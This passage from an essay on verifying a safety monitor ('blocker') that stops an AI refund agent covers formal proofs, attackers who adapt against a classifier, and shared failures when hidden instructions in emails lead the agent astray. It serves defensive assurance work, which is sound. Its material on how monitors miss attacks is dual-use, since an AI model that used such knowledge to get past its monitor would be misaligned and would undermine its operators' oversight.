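A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only a sample. For the refund rule, a proof could show that no sequence of tool calls makes the blocker release a single refund of more than 200 euros without approval. Tests can miss faults like the one at Yakima, where the Therac-25's software skipped a check on every 256th run, but such a proof would expose them.

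Engineers have proved comparable results about real software. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* proves that seL4, a small kernel (the core program of an operating system), limits what each program can write to and how its permissions can change. A computer checked the proofs, which hold for the kernel's C code. Separate work has extended proofs about seL4's C code to the executable program, including on 64-bit RISC-V processors, so compiler errors cannot invalidate them. Such a kernel could keep an agent from overwriting a blocker on the same computer, which is part of what Anderson meant by tamper-proof.

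These proofs still assume that the hardware matches its mathematical description. A proof about the refund blocker would also assume that the order records are true and that the formal rule expresses what the shop meant. If the rule leaves out vouchers, the proof checker will still confirm that the blocker enforces the rule. An assessor therefore has to read the theorem and its assumptions, and should then run the proof checker on the exact version of the blocker that the shop uses. If the checker is trustworthy, the assessor doesn't need to read the proof itself, which may be thousands of lines long.

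### Attackers who adapt

A miss rate measured on ordinary demands does not apply to an attacker, who chooses the demands. Suppose the blocker uses a trained classifier to spot fraudulent complaints and misses one in 1,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 varied complaints has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can then reuse whatever worked, and the classifier may miss those complaints close to 100 per cent of the time.

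The shop could lock an account after five blocked attempts. This would reduce an attacker's chance of success to about 0.5 per cent per account, but one with 200 accounts would still have 1,000 attempts.

Hiring people to attack the blocker helps find faults, but the result is hard to use as evidence. Anderson observed that the outcome depends heavily on the team's skill, and that if the team finds nothing, the system's security is unknown. A report on such a test should at least state how long the attackers worked, what they knew about the rules, and whether they could change their approach after each block.

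Limits that do not depend on recognising an attack are more convincing. If the blocker caps unapproved refunds at a total of 2,000 euros a day, an attacker cannot exceed that amount, however the attack is worded, provided every refund passes through the blocker and nobody can tamper with the total. The shop can prove or exhaustively test that cap, which it could never do for a classifier.

### Independence, reaction time and fallback

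A single cause can make both an agent and its blocker fail, as it can with paired valves in a plant or similar sensors in a car. Suppose hidden instructions in emails cause the agent to propose a harmful action in 1 per cent of conversations, and a second language model, acting as the blocker, misses 1 per cent of harmful actions in ordinary tests. If these failures were independent, one conversation in 10,000 would end in harm. But if the second model misses 30 per cent of the harmful actions these instructions cause, the figure is 30 in 10,000. The shop should therefore test the blocker on cases where the agent fails. It should also list what the agent and blocker share, such as the underlying model, the order database and maintenance staff.

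To verify reaction time, a tester compares the blocker's longest delay under heavy load with the time before the action does harm. An average delay isn't enough because it can hide a single slow response. The shop could test at twice its recent peak volume, as EU trading firms must. Since a refund can wait, the greater danger is that the payment system stops waiting for the blocker and pays. A tester can check for this by switching off the blocker during a busy hour and confirming that no refunds go out.

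Testers also need to trigger the fallback in every situation where the blocker may act. If the fallback refers cases to people, the evidence has to include staffing. Suppose the agent refers 60 refunds an hour and the employees can examine 20. After an eight-hour day, 320 customers are waiting, and the employees may start approving requests without reading them. Testers could detect this by planting requests that the employees should refuse, just as they could plant applications in recruitment.

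### Wrongful blocks

Ligatti and colleagues call a blocker "sound" if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and "transparent" if it preserves the meaning of behaviour that already obeys the rule. A blocker that refuses every refund is sound but useless. Transparency is relative to the rule, so if the rule forbids too much, a transparent blocker will still refuse refunds that customers are owed.

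A maker has to count missed and wrongful blocks separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) use an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's blocker, with two missed interventions and two needless ones. If only 20 of those decisions called for an intervention, the blocker failed in one of every ten cases where it was needed, even though it missed only two interventions in 50,000 decisions. They also show that a log which records failures without their type can lead even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

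It can be hard to tell whether a block was necessary. When a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and they warn that the answer depends on the simulation. The shop's task is easier because an employee can check the next day whether the customer was entitled to a blocked refund. The shop should decide what share of wrongful blocks it will tolerate before it looks at the results. That share should be lower where a block does more harm, as with insulin, since a wrongful suspension can put a patient in hospital while a one-day delay to a refund is a nuisance.

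### Changes and upkeep after release

The evidence applies only to one version of the blocker in one setting. The shop should record a digital fingerprint of the rules and the name of the person who approved each change, and should not let anyone change a rule alone. After any change to the rules, the tools or the agent's model, it can replay stored cases and investigate every answer that differs from the earlier one. New tools need particular attention because each may give the agent a way to reach the customer's money that the blocker does not cover.

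Once the agent is in service, the shop can send a dummy request for 201 euros through the live system every morning and check that the blocker holds it. As Buncefield showed, a test must also leave the blocker working. The number of blocks per week is also worth tracking, because a sudden rise may mean that the agent has changed or that someone is attacking it, and a fall to zero may mean that requests no longer reach the blocker.

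Operating experience can also support a gradual expansion. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers an airliner type that may make 100 million to a billion flights, although tests before certification might provide only 1,000. Those tests cannot support confidence in the whole service life, but they may support confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months are safe, they support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. The shop could similarly start with a few hundred customers. If a new model for the agent produces different demands, much of the earlier experience no longer counts.

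### Leveson's objection

Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, argues that safety belongs to the whole system, including its operators and management. She therefore rejects a premise behind much of this evidence, that safety can be established by examining one component. In the software-related accidents she has studied, the software usually did what its requirements stated, but the requirements were wrong, so testing or proving the software against them would not have prevented the accidents. She is also sceptical of failure probabilities for software, since they leave out accidents in which no component fails.

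One of Leveson's examples is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket. It was safe there, but when engineers reused it in Ariane 5, it led to the loss of the launcher and its payload. Leveson would start from the hazards of the complete system, derive the requirements for each part from them, and design each part to meet its requirements from the beginning.

The shop could have an accident of this kind. Its employee approves a 350-euro refund because she assumes the blocker has verified the damage, and the blocker releases the money because she has approved it. Neither has checked whether the machine was broken, so a fraudster is paid even though the blocker followed its rule.

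A defender of blockers can reply with a narrower claim. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, concluded that a small protective kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur, meaning cases in which the system does something it must not do. The guarantee does not cover failures to do what the system should, and it holds only for rules about things the kernel controls. The shop's blocker controls whether a refund goes out, but not whether a coffee machine works. Wika and Knight, in *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, add the practical advantage that engineers can verify properties of a small kernel instead of a large body of application software.

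The shop could make a bounded claim such as "No refund above 200 euros goes through this payment provider unless an employee has approved that exact refund, provided that the agent has no other means of payment and nobody has altered the approval records." An assessor can test or prove each part of this claim, but it does not cover whether the refunds are justified.

Even with this reply, much of Leveson's argument holds, because the conditions in the claim are facts about the surrounding system, and someone has to analyse that system to find them. Her objection refutes a maker who infers from a working blocker that the whole product is safe, but it is weaker against the bounded claim, since an analysis of the whole system also needs reliable facts about its parts. A written claim listing the flight conditions assumed for the Ariane 4 software could have given the Ariane 5 engineers a reason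 to analyse the software again before reusing it.
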